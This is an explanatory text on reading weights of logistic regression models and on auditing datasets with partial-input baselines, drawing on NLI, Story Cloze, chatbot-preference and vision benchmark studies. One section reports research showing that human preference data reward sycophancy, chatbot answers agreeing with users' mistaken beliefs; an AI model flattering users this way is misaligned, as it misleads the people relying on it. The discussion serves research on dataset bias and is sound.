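A larger constant $c$ gives smaller weights. Manning derives the L2 penalty from a prior that the weights are normally distributed around zero with variance $\sigma^2$, which makes $c = 1/(2\sigma^2)$. Manning recommends $c = 1$ as a value that works well. For the coin that landed heads four times out of four, setting $c = 1$ gives a weight of about 0.68 instead of an infinite one, and the predicted probability of heads is 66%.

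The two penalties differ in how steep they are near zero. The slope of the log-likelihood in the direction of $w_i$ is the observed count of feature $i$ minus its predicted count, and at the optimum this gap has to balance the slope of the penalty. The slope of the L2 penalty is $2cw_i$, which vanishes at zero, so even a tiny gap moves the weight away from zero. The slope of the L1 penalty is $c$ however small the weight is, so the weight leaves zero only if the gap at zero is larger than $c$.

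Take two invented words in a dataset with two balanced labels, and let $c$ be 3:

| Uses of the word | Uses with label 1 | Gap at zero | Weight, no penalty | Weight, L2 | Weight, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | infinite | 0.29 | 0 |
| 400 | 220 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

By chance, label 1 would occur with two uses of the rare word and 200 uses of the common one. The L2 penalty shrinks the rare word's weight but still leaves it above the common word's, even though four co-occurrences with the label are weak evidence. The L1 penalty sets the rare word's weight to zero. In maximum-entropy terms, L1 lets each predicted count differ from the observed count by up to $c$ examples, and a feature gets zero weight if its predicted count is already within that margin without it.

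A penalty can thus largely replace the frequency cut-offs used in screening. Manning points out that dropping a rare feature is the same as fixing its weight at zero. He advises against cut-offs where possible because they usually lower accuracy in a model that already has a proper penalty. In one set of results he cites for labelling words with their parts of speech, a penalty raised accuracy from 96.54% to 97.10% overall and from 85.20% to 88.20% on words absent from the training data.

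### Choosing the penalty and the units

The standard way to choose $c$ is cross-validation. The auditor divides the training examples into, say, ten parts, fits the model to nine of them with a given $c$, and computes the log-likelihood of the tenth. The auditor repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the ten results to get the score for that $c$. After scoring a range of values, the auditor picks one and refits the model to all the training examples. The value with the best score often leaves too many features to read, so a common variant takes the largest $c$ whose score is within one standard error of the best.

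Each writer's examples should all go into the same part, as in the split between training and test sets, or the procedure will choose too weak a penalty. Any word screening also has to run again in each round, using only the nine training parts.

The penalty depends on the size of $w_i$, so the result depends on the units of the feature. Suppose 100 extra words add 1 to the log-odds of a label. If the feature counts single words, its weight is 0.01. If it counts hundreds of words, its weight is 1, and the penalty for the same effect is 100 times as large under L1 and 10,000 times as large under L2. Researchers usually standardise such features by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The weight then gives the change in log-odds per standard deviation.

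Indicator features are better left as 0 and 1. A word that occurs in 1% of texts has a standard deviation of about 0.1, and dividing the feature by this shrinks the L1 penalty for the same effect tenfold. Standardising would therefore let in the rare coincidences the penalty is meant to exclude.

A single weight for length also assumes that each extra word has the same effect. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied French users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers and found that one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that assuming preferences are linear when they are not can distort comparisons of how much each criterion matters. A simple precaution is to replace length with an indicator feature for each range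 of lengths.

### From weights to odds

The exponential of a weight is an odds ratio, so the weight of 0.62 for "not" in Niven and Kao's argument dataset multiplies the odds by about 1.86. With more than two labels, the odds ratio between any two of them is the exponential of the difference between a property's weights for those labels.

An increase in odds is easy to mistake for an increase in probability. If a feature raises the odds by 19%, a 50% probability becomes 54.3%, and a 90% probability becomes 91.5%. The change in probability depends on what the other features contribute, even though the odds ratio is the same for every example.

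### Weights depend on the other features

Manning's tutorial has an example with two rain sensors that always give the same reading. Rainy and sunny days are equally common, and the sensors read positive on three quarters of the rainy days and one quarter of the sunny ones. The second sensor adds no information, so the probability of rain after two positive readings is 3/4, the same as after one.

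The naive Bayes classifier estimates each feature's relation to the label separately and multiplies the results as if the features were independent. With two copies of the sensor, it scores rain at $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac34$ and sun at $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac14$, which gives rain a probability of 9/10. With $n$ copies, its estimated odds of rain are $3^n$ to 1, so five copies give 243 to 1.

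A maximum-entropy model cannot do this, because its predicted counts would then exceed the observed ones. The odds of rain have to stay at 3 to 1 however many copies there are, so the copies' weights must add up to $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. If the weights are equal, two sensors get 0.55 each and ten get 0.11 each. The probabilities are right in both cases, but someone who saw ten weights of 0.11 might dismiss every sensor, even though any one of them would have a weight of 1.10 in a model of its own.

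Only the sum of the copies' weights affects the predictions, so the likelihood does not determine how the weight is divided among them, though the penalty may. For two sensors, an equal split has an L2 penalty of $0.55^2 + 0.55^2 \approx 0.60$ (leaving out the constant $c$), while putting all the weight on one sensor has a penalty of $1.10^2 \approx 1.21$. L2 therefore divides the weight equally. Under L1, both solutions have a penalty of 1.10, as does any split in between, so the result depends on the details of the fitting software. Features in real data are rarely exact copies, but with two near-copies, a few chance examples can determine which one L1 keeps. The sparse list then includes one cue and omits the other, and another sample from the same source might reverse them.

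The same thing happens with overlapping features of different kinds. Manning's other example is a model that recognises names, applied to the word "Grace" in "at Grace Road". These are three of its features, with their weights for the labels person and location:

| Feature | Person | Location |
|---|---|---|
| The previous word is "at" | −0.73 | 0.94 |
| The word is "Grace" | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| The word begins with "G" | 0.45 | −0.04 |

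Summed over all features, the scores are −0.58 for person and 2.68 for location, which gives odds of about 26 to 1 for location, the correct answer. "Grace" is a common first name, yet it shifts the odds towards person by only 3%, while the initial "G" shifts them by 63%. Manning explains that "Grace" is associated with persons in the training data but adds little once the model has features for the start of the word. The L2 penalty also favours the initial letter, because for a weight of the same size, a feature that covers many names improves the likelihood more than one that covers a single name.

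A small weight therefore does not rule out a link between a cue and a label. The 0.03 for "Grace" measures only how much the word adds to the other features, so the training data may still link it with persons. If an auditor removed the initial-letter features, the weight of "Grace" would rise even though the data had not changed.

### Large weights on unrelated features

The opposite error is also possible, because a feature with no relation to the label can get a nonzero weight if it helps to correct another feature. Such a feature is called a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example. One feature is the signal plus a disturbance, $x_1 = s + d$, and the other is the disturbance alone, $x_2 = d$. The best prediction of $s$ is $x_1 - x_2$, which gives $x_2$ a weight of −1 although it contains no signal.

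*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical version, in which a blood marker indicates a disease but has a different normal level in men and women. In an example with invented numbers, the marker is 10 in healthy women, 12 in ill women, 13 in healthy men and 15 in ill men. The disease is equally common in both sexes, so sex alone doesn't help predict it. The marker alone classifies at most three of the four groups correctly, because any threshold low enough to catch the ill women also catches the healthy men. Subtracting 3 from the men's values separates ill from healthy perfectly. A linear model does this by giving "male" a weight three times as large as the marker's, with the opposite sign. A clinician who read the weights could easily conclude, wrongly, that men are less prone to the disease.

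Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, raised the problem for brain scans, where a surgeon might use such weights to decide where to cut. In one of their examples, the first of two measurements averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. Their correlations with the class are 0.83 and 0.04. Within each class the two measurements are negatively correlated, so the second contains information about the noise in the first. The best linear classifier gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class. The classifier would be less accurate without this large weight, so the weight is not an estimation error.

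In text, similarly, the number of negations in a document grows with its length. If a label depends on the number of negations per word, the model can give length a negative weight even though documents under both labels are equally long.

Penalties do not solve this problem. Haufe and colleagues simulated a grid of sensors with a known signal location and compared the fitted weights with the true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. All the fitted models put large weights on a corner of the grid that had no signal. Those weights were highly stable across repeated simulations and would have passed a significance test.

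What does help is to compute, for each feature, its covariance with the model's output. Haufe and colleagues call the result an activation pattern. In vector form it is $a = \Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ holds the variances and covariances of the features over the whole dataset. In their two-measurement example the variances are 3.27 and 0.15, the covariance is −0.30 and the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, so

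$$a_1 = 3.27 \cdot 1 - 0.30 \cdot 2 = 2.67, \qquad a_2 = -0.30 \cdot 1 + 0.15 \cdot 2 = 0.$$

The suppressor drops out of the pattern. In the simulation, such patterns correlated with the truth at 0.96 to 0.99. But a pattern is only as good as the model behind it, so Haufe and colleagues advise checking the model's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

Some popular alternatives to reading weights have the same weakness. Wilming and colleagues tested many explanation methods on synthetic images with known signals, including LIME and SHAP, which assign importance scores to the parts of an input. Most of the methods could not distinguish informative pixels from suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows mathematically that permutation importance, the loss of accuracy from shuffling a feature's values, also assigns importance to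 suppressors. The score correctly shows that the model depends on the suppressor, but it is a mistake to read it as a description of how the suppressor relates to the label.

### Checking the reading

Refitting on resamples shows how much the weights depend on chance. The auditor samples the training examples with replacement to make a new set of the same size, refits the model, and repeats this several hundred times. For each feature, the results give a range of weights and, under L1, the share of refits in which the weight was not zero. Twins alternate across refits, with one getting a nonzero weight when the other's is zero. If a few writers produced most of the examples, the auditor should resample writers instead of examples. This test does not detect suppressors, because their weights can be stable across refits, as Haufe's are.

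The auditor can catch them by reporting each feature's individual association with the label next to its weight in the full model. If a feature has a strong association but a small weight, other features carry the same information, as with "Grace". A large weight despite a weak association suggests a suppressor, or a cue whose effect other features had masked.

Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users see answers from two anonymous chatbots and choose the better one. Their logistic regression has a term for each of the 116 chatbots, to account for its overall quality, and terms for the differences in style between the two answers. The table shows how the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of each kind of formatting. The last column uses the 127,092 votes with complete measurements.

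| Feature | Alone | With the other four | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The first column shows that answers with more lists win more often. The estimate for lists shrinks and is not statistically significant in the last column because these answers also tend to be longer and to have more bold text and headers, so reading only that column would wrongly suggest that lists don't matter. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against treating any of these numbers as a feature's own contribution. Including terms for the chatbots also changes the estimates. In the full model, longer sentences are associated with 23.7% higher odds of winning without those terms but only 2.3% with them, so most of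 the apparent preference for long sentences was a preference for particular chatbots that happen to write them.

The last check is to remove correlated features as a group and measure how much held-out accuracy falls. Dropping both rain sensors lowers accuracy from 75% to 50%, but dropping only one doesn't lower accuracy, because the other takes over its weight. The auditor has to choose the groups, and can base them on correlations in the training data or on a common origin, such as all the phrases that reveal a tribunal's decision. Groups that are too narrow understate the loss, because the model can use related features left outside them instead.

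### What human raters reward

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. Any cue that is more common in the preferred responses can therefore shape the chatbot. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a regression on named features to test whether such data reward sycophancy, the habit of seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistaken belief.

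They randomly sampled 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. A language model, Claude 2, suggested features, and the researchers merged those with similar meanings into a list of about two dozen, including "truthful", "empathetic", "concise", "authoritative" and "better supported". Two of the features were whether a response agrees better with the beliefs and preferences the user states, and whether it agrees better with those the user implies. A second model, GPT-4, labeled which response in each pair had more of each feature, or marked the two as equal. The researchers checked its labels by hand and got similar results with labels from Claude 2.

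Each feature is +1 if response A has more of it, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they are equal. The model is a binary logistic regression that predicts whether the rater preferred A.

The weights, written $\alpha_i$, have a Laplace prior, a distribution with a sharp peak at zero. Its logarithm is $-|\alpha_i|/b$ plus a constant, so the prior is a form of the L1 penalty. Sharma and colleagues used held-out data to choose $b = 0.01$, which corresponds to $c = 100$. They then drew 6,000 samples from the distribution of plausible weights, which gives a range for every weight. Sampling pulls the weights of weak features towards zero without removing those features, whereas a search for the single best set of weights would have set some to exactly zero.

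The sparse model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly. A neural preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%. Two dozen named features therefore predict the raters' choices almost as well as the neural model, though this result doesn't show whether the neural model uses those features.

The individual effects are small. If two responses differ in only one feature, the one with more of it wins up to about 56% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 0.24 and an odds ratio of 1.27. The model can still be fairly accurate because responses usually differ in several ways at once. Five advantages with a weight of 0.2 each add up to 1.0, which gives a 73% chance of winning.

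Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors, though the data also favored truthful responses. The weights of the two agreement features had a correlation of −0.3 across the samples, the strongest negative correlation of any pair, so Sharma and colleagues reported their combined effect. They also refitted the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and then refitted it with single features removed. Agreement stayed near the top throughout, but "authoritative" came first in some of these fits.

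Removing features one at a time shows how a model performs without each cue, but only for cues the researchers thought to include. Their list does not measure length directly, although "concise" and "rigorous" capture some of it, and later studies found length to be important. The weights also do not predict what happens when a developer optimises for preference, because all the features then change together. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common.

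### Later regressions on preference data

The agreement features in that study do not distinguish agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. To make this distinction in three datasets, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge the validity of each user's claim and grade how strongly each response endorsed it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points; the rest were ties. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

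In HH-RLHF, the margin was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but 3.4 points for invalid claims about moral or personal matters, so much of the agreement that raters rewarded there was with valid claims. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, with a margin of 23.4 points on invalid moral or personal claims. In Community Alignment, the margin on such claims was −2.3 points. These margins do not control for other features, so agreeable responses may also have won because they were longer or better written. The result does not contradict the weight that Sharma and colleagues found, but it weakens the case for interpreting that weight as a general preference for flattery.

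Length and formatting matter enough that some rankings now adjust for them. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that since May 2025, the default leaderboard of Arena.ai, which grew out of Chatbot Arena, has controlled for answer length and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. These effects don't always have the same sign. *GeoArena* (2025), which collects votes on how well models reason about geography from images, reports a weight of 0.526 for length but −0.153 for headers and −0.117 for bold and italic text. Raters may dislike heavy formatting in such explanations, or length may have absorbed any advantage from formatting, and it isn't possible to tell which from the weights alone.

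A list of top weights can also contain the same cue twice. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a linear model with 50 features to preferences from Reddit. Its largest weights include −0.172 for "provides minimal detail and context" and 0.170 for "is longer and more detailed". These descriptions are nearly opposite, so they probably split the weight that a single feature for detail would have had, and ranking features by the size of their weights understates how much detail matters.

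Asking raters what they value is no substitute for fitting a regression to their ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people who had first stated how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. Features the survey never mentioned, including length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the seven qualities. People who said they cared more about a quality did not give higher ratings to responses that scored higher on its text measure. More concrete comments were informative, since people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight.

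*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, using logistic regressions on seven preference datasets and controlling for length. A sparse autoencoder found most of the features, and a language model named them. Direct answers and structured formatting did well across datasets, but most other preferences were particular to one or a few of them. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Refusing the user's request lowered the win rate in Chatbot Arena by 31 percentage points, often because voters preferred a response with unsafe content. If a developer pools such datasets, weights with opposite signs may average to a value that describes none of the datasets.

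In Community Alignment, responses that stressed sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of these conversations. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The regression has no feature for whether the user's question concerns the environment, so a preference model that learned the same association could penalize a good answer to a user who asked how to reduce waste.

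## Withholding part of the input to see what the remaining cues can predict

A model fitted to cues from the whole input may get some of its accuracy from doing the task properly, since cues such as the word overlap between an SNLI caption and a hypothesis are partly legitimate evidence. An auditor can avoid much of this ambiguity by removing an essential part of the input, such as the caption, and fitting a model, called a partial-input baseline, to the rest. A hypothesis alone should reveal little about whether it follows from a caption, so accuracy well above chance means that the hypotheses contain other cues to the label.

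### The procedure

The auditor deletes the chosen part from both the training and test examples and trains a new model on the remainder. Deleting it only from the test examples is a weaker check, since a model trained on complete inputs may fail on incomplete ones merely because they are unfamiliar.

Write $a$ for the part of the input that remains. No classifier that uses only $a$ can have an accuracy higher than

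$$A^* = \sum_a p(a)\,\max_y p(y \mid a),$$

which is the accuracy of always choosing the most probable label given $a$. If $a$ holds no information about the label, $A^*$ equals the majority rate, the accuracy of giving the most common label every time. A fitted model's accuracy on held-out examples estimates a lower bound on $A^*$, because a better model might find more cues. A high score therefore shows that cues exist, but a low one does not clear the dataset, especially if the model is linear and the cues matter only in combination.

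When labels are unbalanced, accuracy should be compared with the majority rate. In a set of yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), answering "no" every time scores 52.0%. A medical language model that received no images scored 55.3%, with an uncertainty interval from 53.1% to 57.5%. It therefore gained about three points from the text, whereas a 50% baseline would have put the gain at about five. One of the systems that received the images scored only 58.2%.

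A score can also exceed the majority rate because of a mistake in the procedure, such as using the test examples to screen words. To check for this, the auditor can randomly shuffle the labels among all the examples, which breaks every real link between text and label, and repeat the entire procedure, including the screening, the split and the choice of penalty. The accuracy should then be close to the majority rate. If it is clearly higher, information about the test labels is leaking into the model. The auditor will miss such a leak if they shuffle the labels only for the final fit and keep a word list chosen with the true labels.

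Repeating the shuffle also gives a significance test. If none of 99 shuffled runs scores as high as the real one, the p-value is 1/100. The shuffle has to preserve the structure of the data. In the Story Cloze task, every story has one right and one wrong ending, so the auditor would swap the two labels in a random half of the stories.

### Story endings without the story

The designers of the Story Cloze task tried to prevent shortcuts by having the same person write both endings to a story, so that differences between writers could not reveal the answer. Nine simple baselines scored close to chance. Schwartz and colleagues nevertheless solved much of the task with their logistic regression on the style of the endings alone.

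After training on 3,366 single endings, the model labeled 64.5% of new ones correctly. In the actual task, each story has two endings, and exactly one is right. When the model gave both the same label, Schwartz and colleagues reversed the less certain one, which amounts to choosing the ending with the higher probability of being right. The model then chose correctly on 72.4% of the 1,871 test stories. Guessing would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

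Most of the rise from 64.5% to 72.4% is a statistical effect of comparing two endings instead of classifying one. If the scores of the two endings were independent and normally distributed, 64.5% on single endings would correspond to about 70% on pairs. The rest may come from features that have the same value in both endings, because they add the same amount to both scores and cancel out.

The best system at the time, which did use the stories, was only 2.3 points more accurate. A neural language model that compared the probability of each ending with and without the story reached 67.7%. Adding its scores to the logistic regression raised accuracy from 72.4% to 75.2%, while people score 100%. These are the features with the largest weights in the classifier of single endings:

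| Feature of the ending | Sign of | Weight | Share of endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a proper noun | wrong | 0.21 | 54.8% |
| Has a noun before the full stop | wrong | 0.17 | 47.5% |
| Has two nouns before the full stop | wrong | 0.15 | 5.1% |
| Contains a verb form in "-ing" | wrong | 0.11 | 10.1% |
| Begins with a proper noun and a past-tense verb | wrong | 0.11 | 41.9% |
| Has "ed" before the full stop | right | 0.17 | 6.5% |
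| Contains the characters "and" and a space | right | 0.15 | 13.6% |
| Contains an adjective | right | 0.14 | 45.8% |
| Contains "to" and a verb | right | 0.13 | 20.1% |
| Contains the characters "d th" | right | 0.12 | 10.9% |

Schwartz and colleagues are cautious about such lists because rare features can get large weights, so they considered only features that occur in at least 5% of the endings. Overlap between features is another reason for caution. An ending that begins "John was" has both a proper noun at the start and a proper noun followed by a past-tense verb, so its log-odds of being wrong rise by 0.21 + 0.11 = 0.32, which multiplies the odds by 1.38. No single feature in the table changes the odds by more than about 23%, and the model gets its accuracy by adding up many small effects.

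In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) found that right endings were more positive in sentiment than wrong ones, with a p-value of about $10^{-54}$, and slightly longer, averaging 8.7 words and punctuation marks against 8.5. These differences barely help prediction. A model using only sentiment, length and a measure of grammatical complexity chose the right ending 50.3% of the time, compared with 69.7% using only word sequences and 71.5% using all the features.

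### Hypotheses without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues withheld the caption in SNLI and gave a classifier only the hypothesis. The classifier, fastText, represents a text by its words and pairs of adjacent words and otherwise ignores word order. It chose the correct label out of three 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it scored 53.9% for the genres in its training data and 52.3% for other genres, compared with about 35% for the same baseline. A logistic regression and a neural network gave similar results, so the finding does not depend on one kind of model.

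The 67.0% does not mean that two thirds of the hypotheses give their label away, because guessing already gets a third of them right. For a rough conversion, suppose that cues settle the label for a share $g$ of the examples and that the model falls back on the most common label for the rest. If $m$ is the majority rate, the accuracy is $g + (1-g)m$, and therefore

$$g = \frac{\text{accuracy} - m}{1 - m}.$$

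For SNLI, $g = (0.670 - 0.343)/(1 - 0.343) \approx 0.50$. Most cues only make a label more likely, so $g$ is better used as a scale for comparing datasets than as a count of affected examples. The strongest cues in SNLI are also rare. None of the five words most closely associated with contradictions occurs in more than 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier must be combining many words.

Hypotheses written by experts also contain cues. In MedNLI, physicians wrote the hypotheses from the notes of intensive-care patients. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, trained fastText on the hypotheses alone and scored 62.6%, against 33.3% for chance. Contradictions often claimed good health, as in "normal heart rhythm" or "no history of falls". Neutral hypotheses mentioned common conditions and habits, such as obesity and smoking, and entailments replaced specific terms with general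 ones, such as a drug's name with "antibiotic". Hypothesis length, which helps predict the label in SNLI, was about the same for all three labels. When the classifier also received the patient notes, its score fell to 51%, probably because the words of the notes diluted those of the hypothesis. A simple model can therefore score higher on part of the input than on all of it.

The auditor needs to train the baseline on the dataset under examination, since cues differ between datasets. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected hypotheses in three rounds and paid writers a bonus for sentences that fooled a current model. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored between 29.4% and 33.1% on the three new test sets, no better than chance. When the training data included the new data, the scores were 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%, so the new hypotheses evidently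 had their own cues.

The full-input model trained on the same data scored 44.4% on the third round, barely more than the 42.8% from the hypotheses alone. A low partial-input score can therefore show only that a dataset is difficult, not that models make good use of the complete input.

### Hypotheses written by language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, repeated the test on hypotheses that three language models wrote under SNLI's instructions. They trained a naive Bayes classifier on single words and fine-tuned BERT, both without the captions. To check the labels, they read 300 complete pairs from each collection and recorded how often they agreed.

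| Writer of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT | Researchers' agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (a third of SNLI) | 64% | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral | 80% | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 | 85% | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | 94.3% |

On hypotheses written by each of the three language models, BERT matched the label from the hypothesis alone at least as often as the researchers did after reading both sentences, though the differences are small enough to be sampling error. BERT can do this well without the caption because the label records which kind of sentence the language model was prompted to write, and the model's wording can reflect that prompt even when the sentence does not entail or contradict the caption.

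Most of the accuracy comes from a few words. Proebsting and Poliak ranked words by a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from independence, and gave naive Bayes only the top words, from one up to 50. With these short lists, the classifier was far more accurate on the language models' hypotheses than on SNLI, because individual telltale words appear in more of the models' hypotheses. "Sleeping" appears in about 3% of SNLI's contradictions, whereas "swimming" appears in about a third of GPT-4's. Roughly 37% of Mistral's entailments contain "There", and 99% of the uses of that word are in entailments.

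Some of these cues also appear in human-written hypotheses. Naive Bayes trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 82% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 64% on SNLI's own, so GPT-4 seems to use some of the same cues more consistently than people do. Naive Bayes trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scored only 51% on SNLI.

The simple classifiers reach a $g$ of 0.29 on MNLI, 0.44 on MedNLI, 0.45 on Story Cloze and 0.50 on SNLI. Naive Bayes reaches 0.70 on hypotheses written by Mistral, 0.78 on Llama 2's and 0.88 on GPT-4's. Replacing human writers with language models made this problem worse, at least with an unfiltered prompt and these 2023 models.

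### Cross-validation inside a test set

A baseline that learns from a training set can miss patterns peculiar to the test set. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”*, argue that designers should look for these patterns directly, because sampling, question templates and human filtering can create them in a particular set of questions. They study benchmarks for models that answer questions about images or videos, and they withhold everything except the text.

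The test-set stress test divides the test questions into five parts. A model trains on only the questions and answers in four parts, then predicts the answers in the fifth. After five rounds, each with a different part held out, every question has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. The average accuracy measures how much of the benchmark is solvable without the images. Each question $x$ also gets a bias score $s(x)$, the model's confidence in the correct answer when $x$ was held out.

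One of the benchmarks is VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about the layout and contents of rooms shown in videos. Brown and colleagues ran the test on hand-designed features with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Because its features are named, the forest serves as a named-cue baseline, although it is not linear and has no weights. It scored about 43%, compared with 34.0% for always giving the most frequent answer and 36.7% for LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that received the videos.

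Simple patterns in the answers lie behind such scores. More than half of the counting questions have an answer of 3 or less, so "2" is a good guess. Other questions ask in what order objects appear in the video, and the clock comes fourth in all 50 correct answers that include one.

### Features that contain answers

Several of the forest's features are statistics of the correct answers. For questions about an object's size, one feature is the average (on a logarithmic scale) of the correct sizes for that category in the four training parts. For a question about a dishwasher, this feature therefore gives the typical size of the benchmark's dishwashers, which average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. On size questions, the forest scored 61.4% and the frequency baseline scored 29.9%, using a measure that gives partial credit for near misses.

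The average size can legitimately count as a cue because any model trained on similar questions could learn the same averages. But it makes the forest's feature importances harder to interpret. The average size received 96.8% of the total importance, and the other five features, including the object category, shared the rest. Since the average is only the category converted into a number, the cue in the question is the word "dishwasher", but the scores obscure this because most of the importance is assigned to the average.

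The statistics must also exclude the held-out answers. If the averages covered the whole test set, the average for a category with only one question would be that question's own answer. The forest's score would then rise without any cue in the text, because its inputs would include the answer it was supposed to predict. Brown and colleagues avoid this by computing the statistics from only the training parts.

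A statistic from the training parts can still leak if calculating it requires the held-out answer. For CV-Bench, a benchmark of questions about images, one candidate feature was how often the question's correct answer had been correct for the same pair of objects in the training parts. Calculating this requires the correct answer, so Brown and colleagues left the feature out of their reported scores. An auditor can detect such leaks with a variant of the shuffled-label control, shuffling only the held-out answers and recalculating the features. If a held-out question's feature changes, that feature depends on the answer.

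Answer statistics can also make the score too low. In the training parts, each example's own answer largely determines the average for a rare category, so the feature looks more reliable than it will be on new questions. The forest may then rely on it too heavily. Calculating each training example's statistics from other training examples reduces the problem.

### Knowledge from pretraining and patterns in the test set

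Brown and colleagues also ran the stress test with a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in place of the forest. A language model may be able to give the usual height of a refrigerator without having learned anything from the benchmark. To separate this ability from patterns learned from the test set, they compared the model's accuracy before and after training on the other test questions, without images in either case.

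| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 25.0% | 56.4% | 31.4 |
| CV-Bench | 40.1% | 73.4% | 33.3 |
| VideoMME | 35.3% | 41.7% | 6.4 |
| MMMU | 34.9% | 43.5% | 8.6 |

The questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench follow templates, which produce regularities that a model can learn. On VSI-Bench, the untrained model scored below the 34.0% frequency baseline, so knowledge from pretraining helped it little. Nine points of its gain from training only brought it up to that baseline, and the other 22 came from more specific patterns.

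The gains are much smaller on MMMU, which tests college-level subjects, and on VideoMME. People and language models wrote the questions in both without fixed templates. This does not make MMMU a good test of vision. Brown and colleagues compared models of different sizes from one family and found that a larger language model improved the MMMU score more than adding the images did. On VSI-Bench, a larger language model hardly helped without the video, while adding the video helped considerably. An auditor who checked only for prior knowledge would have passed VSI-Bench, and one who checked only for test-set patterns would have found fairly little wrong with MMMU.

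The score of an untrained language model is also difficult to interpret for other reasons. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, and four leading models of the time kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy, which suggests that the models had seen some of the data in pretraining. Accuracy fell when the models were told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so an auditor who uses only that kind of prompt will underestimate what the text can predict.

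To measure the patterns in one benchmark more directly, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions from ReXVQA, which covers chest X-rays. They chose a language model released a year before the benchmark, so its pretraining data was unlikely to include the questions. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat every leading model they compared it with on the held-out test questions and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

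### Repairing a dataset

One way to remove cues is to collect the data again under stricter rules. For a new version of Story Cloze, Sharma and colleagues asked writers to alter the last sentence of a complete story until the story no longer made sense. The new ending could differ in length by at most three words, and writers could not simply insert "not". The endings-only model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 64.4%, still far above chance. The best system on the original version used the stories as well as the endings, and its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 60.8%, below that of the endings-only model.

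Instructions to writers may also help reduce shortcuts. Schwartz and colleagues applied their method to COPA, a dataset of causes and effects whose designers had told writers to be brief and to avoid names and slang. The method scored 53.2%, close to chance, though this may be partly because COPA has only 1,000 examples.

Another approach is to delete the examples that a partial-input baseline gets right. Gururangan and colleagues warn that this can create new cues. Suppose that "no" occurs in 100 hypotheses, 80 of which are contradictions. If a designer deletes those 80, "no" becomes a perfect sign that a hypothesis is not a contradiction. Deletion also removes valid examples of inference, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". Researchers also use the baseline to divide examples into easy and hard ones for testing neural models.

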